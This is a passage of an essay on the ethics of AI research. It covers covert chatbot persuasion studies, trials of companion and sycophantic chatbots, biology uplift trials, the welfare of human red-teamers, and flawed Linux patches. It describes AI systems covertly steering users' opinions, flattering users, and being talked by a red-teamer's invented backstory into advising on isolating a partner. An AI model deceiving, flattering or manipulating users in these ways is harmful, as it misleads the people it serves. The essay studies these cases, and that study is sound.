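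In the studies of political opinion, AI moved participants 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary people did and 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. Because assignment was random, this comparison is much fairer than the one on Reddit. The team also surveyed participants again five to ten months later to see whether the effect lasted, which deltas on a forum can't show. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

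Participants in these conversations were poor at spotting false claims, so they could have left with wrong information as well as a new opinion. The main text of the paper doesn't describe a debriefing. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that a debriefing can help. The researchers warned participants in the consent form that information might be inaccurate, then told an AI to argue for conspiracy theories. Afterwards they corrected the false claims for everyone who had seen them, and the corrections reversed the effect on belief.

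Debriefing takes a single sentence when a study conceals only whether a participant's partner is human. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) disclosed this to its 13 human debaters as soon as each dialogue ended.

Paid conversations lose some realism. In Hackenburg and colleagues' political studies, people spent a median of 14 minutes discussing a topic the researchers had given them, which few would do in their own time. The Zurich team was right that such experiments may not show what happens outside them.

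### Eight weeks with a secretly biased chatbot

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) achieved much of the Reddit experiment's realism with people who had signed up. They built their own chatbot, with web search and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It had to argue briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had a normal chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation.

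Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a $1,500 monthly payment, those shifts are about 1 and 21 percentage points. One reason for the gap is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of that group never saw a mention. But this explains only a small part of the gap, because the estimated effect on people who did get a persuasive conversation was still only 0.068 standard deviations. People who gave the chatbot more openings were also no more persuaded. Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief mention of basic income in a conversation about something else is much less persuasive than a sustained argument for or against it.

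Realism matters a great deal, as the Zurich researchers had argued, but it doesn't always require studying people without their consent. Velez and colleagues still had to give up some realism, because participants knew they were in a study and earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. The team also added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Asking a chatbot for help with a budget also differs from asking a forum to challenge your opinions, so the experiment doesn't settle how well undisclosed AI persuades on Reddit.

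Participants gave only weakly informed consent. They were told that they might encounter "persuasive information", which could easily mean a campaign leaflet. Few would have guessed that an assistant planning their holiday had been secretly instructed to influence their views on basic income. Boards at Yale and Columbia declared the study exempt. If they used the exemption for benign behavioural interventions, the intervention had to be brief, and eight weeks is hard to call brief. That exemption also requires participants to agree in advance to being misled.

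Velez and colleagues describe no debriefing, and an earlier test of theirs shows why one would have been worthwhile. In July 2026 they told the chatbot to promote the mental health benefits of social media to about half of their participants, without volunteering any of the harms. The other half got a balanced account. The researchers sensibly told the chatbot to drop the advocacy if a user showed distress. But eight weeks after the test ended, the first group was still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. The difference was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, but some participants may have been parents deciding whether to give a child a phone.

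Revealing the July test immediately would have made people suspicious of the main experiment, but the researchers could have revealed it at the end. A better consent form would also have included a line such as "The assistant may have hidden instructions to influence your opinions, and we will tell you what they were when the study ends."

| Study | What people agreed to | What the researchers hid | Debriefing | Realism lost |
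|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich experiment on Reddit | Nothing | The experiment, the AI, the profiling and the false identities | Public notice from the moderators after the experiment | Very little |
| Archived threads with paid raters | Raters agree to judge arguments | Nothing important | Hardly needed | Raters judge arguments about other people's opinions |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | A study with a text conversation | Whether the partner was human | Not described in the main text | Paid participants and set topics |
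| Costello and colleagues | A conversation that might contain inaccurate information | Which claims were false | Corrections for everyone shown false claims | Participants knew they were in a study |
| Velez and colleagues | Using a chatbot and possibly seeing persuasive information | The chatbot's instructions | None described | Paid use and added prompts about economics |

### Should anyone publish or use the Reddit results?

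The University of Zurich argued for allowing publication because the findings were important and the harm was small. Withholding the paper also does nothing for the people in the experiment, while publishing it could help platforms detect covert AI. Withholding it also shields weak results from scrutiny. Retraction Watch kept a copy of the abstract when the researchers took theirs offline, so the claim that AI is three to six times as persuasive as people is still in circulation, but no journal's reviewers will make the researchers explain what happened to the 583 deleted posts.

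The moderators worried that publication would encourage others to run similar experiments. Papers help researchers get jobs and grants, so a journal that accepts one like this rewards the decision to ignore an ethics committee. Publication can also upset people a second time. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes researchers who retracted a paper about an online community after extensive complaints, although they had reported ethical approval. The lead author, Minna Lyons, apologised for the distress the work had caused.

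Jaidka and Ahmed's study of the released comments is easier to defend. They took no part in the experiment, and all they gain from its misconduct is the data, which Reddit had authorised the moderators to release. They argue that ignoring such episodes doesn't reduce the risk from persuasive AI. Their analysis also shows how often the AI relied on claims of personal experience, which the original abstract doesn't mention.

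They were too confident, though, that AI comments contain no identifiable information. The comments were replies to real users, and at least one of the examples they print begins with a sentence that appears to be the user's own. Anyone who reuses the archive should first remove such quotations and have a review board check the plan.

It would be best for the researchers to release their original methods and totals in a plain technical report that also explains what they did wrong, and for journals to refuse the paper. Other scientists could then check the numbers, and the researchers would get little credit for them. Before releasing anything, the researchers should delete their guesses about each user's ethnicity and politics, since nobody needs those to check how many deltas the comments earned.

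## Recruiting participants for studies that may harm them

Unlike the people on r/ChangeMyView, volunteers can read about a study before deciding whether to take part, and they can leave partway through. But even if they accept the risks, a review board still has to decide whether those risks are reasonable, which is hard when researchers are running the study to learn how large they are.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

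MIT and OpenAI ran their 2025 trial alongside OpenAI's analysis of its own chat logs. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to one of nine groups. Participants used ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice, or with a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. Some chose their own topics, some got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and some got an impersonal one. All had to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

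People who used the chatbot more ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. The differences were small. One standard deviation more daily use was associated with 0.10 points more emotional dependence on a five-point scale and 0.03 points more loneliness on a four-point scale. Participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The voice was assigned at random, and surprisingly, at average levels of use, people with the engaging voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Researchers who monitored only the engaging-voice group for harm would have missed the slightly worse outcomes among people who typed.

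OpenAI and MIT applied jointly to WCG, a commercial review board, which approved the trial. Participants agreed to share their conversations, and OpenAI removed personal details before passing them to MIT. The consent form and every survey listed sources of mental-health support. The researchers monitored daily use for extremes and saw none, but they don't state what they would have counted as extreme.

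The trial had no group without a chatbot, so if many participants had become depressed, the researchers would have struggled to tell whether ChatGPT or the time of year was responsible. Participants earned $100 for completing the full study, which gave anyone who felt worse in the last week a financial reason to keep chatting. Paying by the week would have made it easier to leave.

### Chatbots that take the participant's side

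The team that tested models on posts from r/AmITheAsshole also tested how flattery affects people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unjustified and morally unacceptable.

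On seven-point scales, people who used the flattering chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. The version of the study published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total.

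Stanford's review board approved the 2025 experiments. To limit distress, the researchers asked about fairly low-stakes conflicts, such as leaving someone out. At the end, they told participants which chatbot they had used and that its opinion had been assigned in advance, so it wasn't a real judgement.

That explanation mattered at least as much for the comparison group. A chatbot that calls someone's behaviour morally unacceptable isn't neutral, and a person who already felt guilty might take the judgement seriously. A third group with a balanced chatbot would have shown how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from scolding. Cheng and colleagues gave their final survey before the debriefing, so nobody knows whether the debriefing undid the effect. If it didn't, the person worse off may be someone outside the study, such as a flatmate who never got an apology.

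### Depression scores on a companion app

In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) followed 102 Australian adults who already used role-play companions, chatbots that play a character such as a mentor, friend or romantic partner. For seven days, participants chatted on a platform the researchers had built, and then they stopped for seven days. They filled in the PHQ-8, a standard depression questionnaire, at the start, middle and end.

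Deng and colleagues sorted participants by their starting levels of depression, loneliness and social anxiety. Depression fell during the week of use in the two groups with the highest depression scores. In one of these, a "mild distress" group of just ten people, they report that depression rose significantly after participants stopped chatting. They warn that short-term relief may hide longer-term decline.

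The evidence for this rebound is poor. The reported test statistic, 1.05, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, not the 0.040 printed beside it, and is well short of significance. Both groups were also less depressed at the end of the two weeks than at the start. The chatbot may have contributed little to that improvement, because people with unusually high scores tend to move back towards the average without treatment, and the study had no comparison group.

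The study's safeguards were stronger than its statistical analysis. An ethics committee approved it, and participants could contact a clinical psychologist on the team. The researchers excluded people with a previous medical or psychological diagnosis, and they report no adverse events. They also recruited existing users, so the study added little to what participants were already doing. In the MIT trial, by contrast, about 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode.

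Excluding people with a diagnosis didn't keep distressed people out of the study. Of the 102 participants, 45 fell into one of three vulnerable groups, and 23 of those 45 scored high on depression, loneliness and anxiety together. Screening by diagnosis misses people who have never seen a doctor about their depression.

### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures how much AI improves people's performance at a task, often a dangerous one. The main worry is that participants could use what they have learned to harm others, though they may come to no harm themselves.

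In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 beginners eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that model a process with dangerous uses. Half could use leading AI models and the internet, and half had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, although the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

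Hong and colleagues used harmless stand-ins and kept the tasks separate so that nobody carried out a dangerous process from start to finish. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. These choices made the trial safer but less realistic. The researchers accept that their results can't show whether a beginner could complete a whole project alone.

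Screening mostly selected for inexperience. Participants had to be adults with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, complete safety training and follow the rules. The published methods mention no background checks. Training people without them seems acceptable for basic skills that biology students learn every year, but researchers should check participants' backgrounds if the tasks are more sensitive.

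The AI models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous answers. Participants could use the models only on the study's devices and during sessions, and software recorded what they did. The researchers also gave participants pseudonyms so that assessors wouldn't know who had used AI, and blocked email and messaging to prevent outside help. These measures would also have made leaks less likely.

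Advarra, a commercial review board, approved the trial. Such a board isn't supposed to weigh the long-range effects of a finding, so the researchers also set up an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the risks of publication and authorised it. This is a good model, except that two funders were represented on the advisory board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies whose models the trial tested. Those companies had an interest in publishing a result that showed little uplift.

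Participants signed a consent form and earned an hourly wage, which they kept if they left early, plus a bonus for finishing. Researchers running this kind of trial should also explain in the form why they want to measure these skills, because some volunteers would rather not help with weapons research, even defensive research, and some may not want a record of having taken part.

Researchers can avoid the laboratory by using written and programming tasks, as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) did with 57 beginners. Participants can't have a laboratory accident or gain hands-on skill this way, though they may still read something dangerous. But Hong and colleagues ran their trial because good results on computer-based tasks may overstate how much AI helps with laboratory work.

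### Listing and estimating the harms

Suppose a university team wants to know whether people become dependent on a companion chatbot that tells them it misses them. The team plans to give this version to 500 adults for four weeks and an ordinary version to another 500. The team should first list everything that could go wrong, including for people outside the study.

| Possible harm | How likely | How serious | Main precaution |
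|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting for longer than intended | Likely, because the chatbot encourages it | Usually mild | A daily time limit |
| Seeing less of friends and feeling lonelier | Possible, but probably a small effect on average | Moderate if it lasts | Weekly surveys |
| Acting on flattering advice | Possible, even after one conversation | Depends on the decision, and may fall on someone else | A warning in the consent form |
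| Missing the chatbot when the study ends | Unknown | Mild for most people | A gradual end and a follow-up call |
| A leak of private conversations | Unlikely with good security | Severe for some people | Collecting less and restricting access |
| A suicidal or psychotic crisis | Probably very rare | Extreme | Screening, daily checks and a clinician on call |

The last row is the hardest to estimate because the existing trials are too small to give a rate. Suppose none of the 981 people who completed the MIT trial had a serious crisis. By the rule of three, the researchers could be 95% confident only that the risk over four weeks was below about 3/981, or 0.3%. At a risk of 0.3%, a trial of this size would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no cases. Among a hundred million users, the same risk would mean 300,000 people having a serious crisis within four weeks.

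This is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. But lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take a trial of about 300,000 people in which no one was seriously harmed.

Even the 0.3% is too reassuring if the team counts only people who finished. The MIT trial enrolled 2,539 people, and 1,558 of them are missing from the final figures. Most probably got bored or missed a survey, but anyone the chatbot made miserable would probably be among them. The team should contact everyone who leaves and ask why.

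### Leaving out the people most at risk

Researchers can exclude people who are depressed, very lonely or already attached to a chatbot, because they are the most likely to be harmed and some may find it harder to judge the risk or to stop. This protects them during the study, but the company can then release the chatbot to them with no evidence about how it affects them.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of users are vulnerable and have a 1 in 100 risk of a serious crisis, while everyone else has a 1 in 10,000 risk. A trial of 1,000 people that excluded vulnerable users would probably see no cases. Among 100 million users, there would be 50,000 cases in the vulnerable group and 9,500 among everyone else, so the trial would have excluded the group with 84% of the cases.

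That is a strong reason to include vulnerable people somewhere in the research, but it doesn't justify giving a lonely person a chatbot designed to make them dependent. The team could start with people at low risk and admit others only if the first group does well, with a clinician watching more closely. For the most vulnerable, it would be better to test a protection than a harm. The team could recruit people who already use a clingy companion chatbot every day and randomly move half of them to a calmer version. If the calmer version helps, that is evidence that the clingy one was hurting them, and the study hasn't made anybody's chatbot clingier. This design can't show what happens to someone who is just starting to use a clingy companion. Some people may also be upset to lose a companion they know, so they should be able to switch back.

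### Stopping rules and crises

A stopping rule specifies in advance what result would end the study, for one participant or for all of them. Without one, researchers who have spent a year on a trial will be tempted to wait another week before ending it.

The team could have a clinician call anyone whose PHQ-8 score reaches 10, the usual threshold for moderate depression, or rises by five points. The clinician should be able to take the person off the chatbot without asking the researchers. Several people in the mild distress group that Deng and colleagues followed came close to 10 or passed it, but the paper describes no score at which anyone would step in. The PHQ-8 also omits the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts, so a team that uses it needs another way to find out about them.

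The rule for stopping the whole study should compare the groups, since some people will get worse in any month. Suppose that 22 people with the clingy chatbot deteriorate sharply and only eight with the ordinary one. If the two were equally safe, a split at least this lopsided against the clingy version would occur less than 1% of the time. Someone outside the team should check these numbers weekly and have the power to pause the trial. Frequent checks will cause some false alarms, but stopping a harmless trial early is a less serious mistake than continuing a harmful one.

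A crisis plan also needs people to read alarming messages on the day they arrive. In the companion study, an automated filter flagged 70 of 17,305 exchanges from one week for self-harm. At the same rate, a study of 1,000 people would produce nearly 100 flags a day, which a few trained readers could manage. Many would be false alarms. In one flagged exchange, a participant asked a chatbot playing the fictional drug dealer Walter White whether he would rather die or go to prison, and the chatbot replied in character that it would choose death. This was probably a game, but the participant was in the group with high depression scores, so a person should have looked at the exchange that day. Deng and colleagues, however, describe the filtering as part of their later analysis.

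The team should also program its chatbot to stop playing its role and give the number of a crisis line when the filter flags a message. If nobody reads messages at night, participants need to know that.

### A warning that doesn't spoil the result

Suppose a study compares chatbots, one of which pretends to miss people. If the consent form explains this, participants will notice when the chatbot does it and may laugh it off. Under the Belmont commission's standard for withholding information, the researchers can withhold their hypothesis and how the chatbots differ, but they must tell participants about the possibility of dependence, because it may be more than a minimal risk.

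The consent form could read: "You will use one of two chatbots. Some people who use chatbots a lot feel lonelier or find it hard to stop. Please don't make important decisions because of what yours tells you. We will explain the difference at the end." Both groups read the same warning, so the comparison between them stays fair. The warning may make all participants more careful. If so, the study will understate the effect on ordinary users, who get no such warning, and the researchers can mention this when they publish.

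At the end, the team should tell people which version they had, explain that it had been instructed to show affection, and offer to delete their data. After an experiment on flattery, the team has to do this in the same session, before anyone acts on the advice. The researchers could then check whether the debriefing worked by asking again whether the person thinks they should apologise. After a four-week trial, the team should also call people a month later, including those who dropped out, because missing a companion may take a while to become a problem.

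### Simulated users as a substitute

Ibrahim and colleagues favour simulation for the riskiest studies because a language model playing a lonely user can't be hurt in the way a lonely person can. How well these simulations represent real people is a separate question.

In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) used language models to simulate the participants in an earlier study, which had shown 50 people the start of an AI's answer and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. When the AI sounded confident about college mathematics, people relied on it 90% of the time, but one simulated user never did. In the more careful of two tests, even the best model's reliance rates were off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subjects such as law and mathematics were off by 8.3 points,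 while assuming no differences would have been off by 4.6. Wang and Hu tested only open models, several of them about two years old, and newer ones may do better.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike, showed little realistic frustration, and gave more positive feedback. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which had participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users matched speakers of African American and Indian English least well.

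Both of these studies had users get help from an AI agent with practical tasks, such as shopping, and neither measured loneliness or dependence. But a simulated user who is always agreeable and never fed up would be a particularly bad stand-in for someone in distress. It also can't become dependent. It can only imitate a dependent person based on what the model has learned about such people, so the result may show little more than what the researchers already assumed. Uplift trials have a similar problem, because a model can't easily set aside knowledge that a beginner lacks, and it can't do physical tasks.

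Simulated users are more useful for learning what a chatbot does than how it affects the person using it. Before recruiting anyone, the team with the clingy chatbot could run thousands of simulated conversations and check whether it ever tells a suicidal user to keep a secret or urges a lonely one to drop their friends. If it does, the team can fix or abandon it before a real person uses it. Few boards would let anyone assign teenagers to such a chatbot, so for them these checks may be most of the experimental evidence available before release, but a company shouldn't present the checks as proof that the product is safe.

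## Protecting the people who red-team AI systems

Companies also pay red-teamers to attack a chatbot before its release. Like volunteers in a risky trial, red-teamers know the work may be unpleasant. But researchers often see them as staff, so no review board considers how the work might affect them.

### What a red-teamer does

In a typical session, a contractor testing a companion chatbot might get the topic of domestic abuse. She writes as a man whose wife wants to leave, and asks how to stop her. The chatbot refuses. She invents a sympathetic backstory and tries again, and after twenty messages the chatbot suggests ways to cut the wife off from her friends. The contractor rates how harmful the reply is, records what worked and starts again, perhaps writing as the wife to see whether the chatbot tells her to stay.

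Red-teamers help write the kind of material that content moderators review after other people have posted it. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call the red-teamers' work "interactional labor" and argue that it carries distinct risks. One red-teamer interviewed by Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, read white supremacist blogs to learn how the bloggers talk. Zhang and colleagues also found that the better people were at red-teaming, the worse they could feel about themselves.

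Many people still red-team AI systems manually. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists manual red-teaming projects, many from 2026, that range in size from fewer than 100 people to more than 1,000.

### Research subjects, workers or both

Whether red-teamers are human subjects depends on whether the study's information is about them. If 50 contractors attack a chatbot and the paper reports only how often the attacks succeeded, the information is about the chatbot, and the study may have no human subjects. If the paper also reports that contractors with acting experience succeeded more often, the contractors are subjects, even though they did the same work.

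*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) gives a typical version of the argument that such workers aren't subjects. Its three paid annotators judged whether reworded safety policies kept their meaning. The paper's ethics checklist describes them as "not human subjects of the research" and their task as "work-for-hire annotation" that didn't need IRB review.

There is a good case that paying people to label data doesn't make them research subjects. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* points out that researchers often label data themselves, and nobody thinks they are experimenting on themselves when they do. If being paid to do the same task made someone a subject, every research assistant would be one.

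The case against is partly about what happens to the data. Weng and colleagues released each annotator's ratings under a code, so another team could study how the three annotators differ. This hardly matters for their harmless task, but it matters more in an example from the crowdworker paper, in which researchers paid people to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies and also sorted the workers' own messages by type of offensive language. Someone could use such a dataset to work out which workers were most inclined to write slurs, or best at it. The crowdworker paper therefore proposes that collecting and releasing information about people should count as human-subjects research, even if the original team never analyses it.

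University boards also read the rule differently. According to the same paper, Whittier College's board says interviews about things or policies may fall outside the definition, while Loyola University's guidance covers any study that interacts with people and presents its data publicly.

More seriously, the "about whom" test has nothing to do with risk. The sentence Weng and colleagues wrote about their annotators would be just as true of people paid to write child abuse scenarios all day. The test even discourages researchers from looking for harm, because a team that surveys its red-teamers' distress for a paper is studying people and needs a review that it might not otherwise need.

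The crowdworker paper would leave the protection of workers who aren't research subjects to employment law. That makes sense for pay and hours, but employment law and research ethics rules protect different things, as a rough comparison for the United States shows.

| | Review board | Employment law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Must be reasonable given the study's benefits | The employer must deal with serious known hazards |
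| Stopping | Participants can leave at any time without penalty | Workers can quit, but usually lose their pay |
| Pay | Mustn't be so high that it pressures people to take part | Must reach the minimum wage |
| Injury | No general duty to compensate | Often compensated, but cover for psychological injury varies by state |
| Who is left out | People the study isn't about | Many independent contractors and volunteers |

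An independent contractor who attacks a model for a study of that model can therefore fall outside both systems, and a good deal of red-teaming is done this way.

A red teamer can also be both a worker and a research subject, for example if a company studies its own red team. Employees may find it hard to refuse their manager, so someone else should ask for their consent, and the manager shouldn't find out who declined.

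### How strong is the evidence of harm?

Pendse and colleagues collected no new data and argue mainly by analogy with four other jobs. Actors can have trouble leaving a disturbing role behind, therapists can run out of compassion, conflict photographers have to look closely at suffering, and moderators see distressing material repeatedly. They take a remedy from each job. Red-teamers could "de-role" after a session by doing something to separate themselves from the character they played. They could also vary their topics, monitor their own exposure and talk regularly with colleagues.

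The analogies make harm plausible but can't show how common it is. An actor may play the same part for months, and a photographer sees real victims. Pendse and colleagues also cite research on soldiers who have killed, which is very different from typing threats to a chatbot. Their most relevant comparison is an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual character. Participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real, and they still showed a weaker response when they communicated with her only by text. This is good evidence that pretending to hurt someone can be stressful at the time, but not that it causes lasting injury.

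There is little direct evidence about how red-teaming affects the people who do it. Pendse and colleagues rely heavily on a study by Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed 67 people in content work in 2023. Only nine of them did any red-teaming, and four of those did nothing else. The researchers also interviewed 22 people, seven of whom did red-teaming. Some people in the study described guilt, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger, but nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average. Nearly all the survey respondents were full-time employees or full-time contractors, so the study provides little evidence about gig workers. Pendse and colleagues also acknowledge that red-teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks.

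Newer and better data exist for moderators. In *I've Seen Enough* (2025), Gauthier, Ali and colleagues studied 166 moderators working for international contractors, as well as a separate American group. In both groups, about 26% of moderators scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and 42–49% scored above the cut-off for probable depression. The American moderators also did much worse in clinical interviews than people in data labelling or technical support, though that part of the study had only 45 people in total.

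These rates may not apply to red-teamers. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on harmful content, while most respondents spent 30 to 40. But red-teamers write some of the material themselves, which could make each hour worse. Gauthier and colleagues warn that red-teaming may carry similar risks, but they didn't measure those risks. They found more depression among moderators who thought their workplace cared less about wellness, so red-teamers' risk may depend on their employer as well as the topics they test.

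Similarly, no survey seems to have established what red-teamers usually earn. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reported the pay of some of the people who made ChatGPT less toxic, but they were labelling text rather than red-teaming. More recently, the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reported low wages, unpaid training and a lack of mental health protections among American data workers. A union has an interest in publicising bad conditions, but *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (Dawn, 2025) also describes data work as badly paid.

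### Attacking a stereotype about your own group

People who have faced a stereotype may be the best at spotting it in a model's answers, but reading those answers may also harm them the most. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* with 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans look down on these universities, and their graduates can face discrimination at work and in dating.

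Participants spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to insult people like themselves. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful. Many drew on their own lives; one tutor had a chatbot play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then mocks the tutor to a friend.

The researchers gave participants questionnaires before and after the task. Distress and negative emotions rose by about one standard deviation, a large effect by the usual conventions. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma and thought less of their group, but their individual self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One said that when the AI speaks, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me".

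In interviews, participants said they were proud of their successful attacks, felt they were protecting others like them, and had learned how easily they could manipulate a chatbot. Most were willing to do it again. These benefits seem real, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for distress, because people may be polite to researchers who have just paid them and the questionnaires showed no rise in positive emotions.

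The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether attacking a stereotype about your own group is worse than attacking one about somebody else's. The drop in how people saw their group was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the researchers tested many measures. They also didn't follow up with participants, so nobody knows how long the distress lasted.

The safeguards were good. An ethics board approved the study. The researchers warned applicants about the content and turned away seven who showed signs of trauma, giving them information about counselling. People trained in counselling psychology watched for distress during the sessions, and participants could stop at any time and still receive the full $38. Afterwards they had a breathing exercise, a debriefing and a week's access to free counselling. Kim and colleagues didn't test which of these safeguards helped.

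### A workable protocol

If a company hires 40 contractors to test a companion chatbot for abuse, self-harm and extremist recruitment, it should give them the same protections whether or not an ethics board considers them research subjects.

Before signing, each contractor should see a list of topics with a mild example of each, and cross out any they don't want. They should be able to change their minds later without giving a reason. The company should never use someone's name or photograph to assign them to attack their own group, but it can ask for volunteers and pay them for their expertise. It probably shouldn't copy the trauma questionnaire that Kim and colleagues used, because the law often limits what employers can ask about health, and workers who need the money have a reason to lie on it.

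Nobody has established a safe amount of exposure. Two 45-minute sessions a day would be a cautious start, with other work in between and a different topic every few days. The limit should apply by default, because people absorbed in the task may not want to stop. In the Korean study, 14 of the 20 participants thought 45 minutes was too short, even though average distress had risen.

Contractors who stop early should get paid for the whole session. Whoever hands out the next contracts shouldn't know who stopped, so that the company can't quietly stop offering those people work. The company should also pay by the hour, since a bonus for each harmful reply they elicit rewards people for carrying on when they feel sick. To reward good work, it can pay for clear reports, including reports of failed attacks. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend treating a model's safe replies as achievements.

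De-roling is cheap and unlikely to hurt anyone, so it is worth trying despite the weak evidence. A contractor could use a separate account with an invented name for attacks, log out at the end, and spend ten paid minutes talking to a colleague about how the session felt or about something else. Prepared prompts may also help. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that thinking "I didn't come up with this" was reassuring.

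The company could test whether these measures work by giving prepared prompts to a random half of the team and comparing how the two halves feel. If it wanted to publish the results, the contractors would become human subjects, and the company should take the plan to a review board.

Support has to be something people will use. Everyone Zhang and colleagues surveyed had access to professional help, but only five of the nine red-teamers had used it. Pendse and colleagues cite a study of moderators in which talking to colleagues was associated with lower distress, but using mental health services was not. The services may still help, since the most distressed people may be the ones who seek them out. The company should pay for both peer support and professional help, use counsellors who don't report to it, and keep the support available for several months after a contract ends. Confidentiality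 agreements should state that contractors may discuss how the work affected them with a therapist, a doctor or one another.

Fair pay means at least a decent local wage for all the time the job takes, including training, waiting and debriefing. Kim and colleagues paid $38 for a visit of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour. The company should put these pay terms in its contract with any outsourcing firm, because otherwise the firm may pay workers less and keep the difference.

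Red-teamers also need legal protection, since their job is to produce text that could look like evidence of a crime. The company should give each contractor a letter stating what they may test, promise not to sue them or close their personal accounts for that testing, and cover their legal costs if someone else sues. All the work should stay on company machines. Only a few experts should test whether the model will give instructions for weapons, and they can often stop once it has clearly begun to help.

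A company's permission can't make a crime legal. Sexual images of children are illegal to make or possess in many countries, even for a good purpose, and in some places sexual text about children can be illegal too. Contractors should never try to produce such material unless the law specifically allows it. They can test whether a model refuses harmless requests that resemble the illegal ones. If something illegal appears anyway, they should stop, avoid copying it and call a designated lawyer.

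### What automated red-teaming can take over

Software can take over much of the repetitive work by trying thousands of variations on a known attack and rerunning them whenever the model changes, so people don't have to type the same threat over and over. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated attacks succeeded more often than manual ones on most of its challenges, although people sometimes did better when a challenge called for creativity. Models have improved much since then, so the gap has probably widened. Another model can grade the obvious cases, so people read only the doubtful ones and a sample of the rest.

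Red teaming still needs people to decide what counts as harm. An expert interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said automated tools need human specialists to supply the first examples in a new field. Microsoft's red team has tested how chatbots answer people who are grieving or thinking about self-harm, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) argues that judging such replies takes emotional intelligence. The Korean participants noticed insults that an outsider might have taken for ordinary career advice.

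Automation could make the remaining work worse. Pendse and colleagues warn that if software handles the easy cases, people may spend their whole day on the strangest and most disturbing ones. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) argues that early automation in content moderation may have led to harsher treatment of moderators, who had to work faster without more support. A company that automates most of its red-teaming should use some of the savings to give the remaining people shorter sessions, and shouldn't base their quotas on the software's speed.

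## When AI agents under test reach strangers

Some tests of AI agents affect bystanders, who are neither participants in the experiment nor sources of its data. Unlike red-teamers, who know what they are testing and can ask to stop, bystanders may learn about the test late or never. Research ethics handles this case worst, because a review board starts by looking for the people a study is about, and these studies are about AI agents. Computer security researchers faced this problem before AI agent researchers did.

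### Flawed patches for Linux

The maintainers of Linux, a free operating system, review proposed changes, called patches, from people all over the world. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent them deliberately flawed patches to see whether reviewers would catch the flaws. The researchers used false identities, according to a report by Linux's Technical Advisory Board quoted in Machek (2021). According to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), they sent four patches, one of which turned out to be valid, and none got past review.

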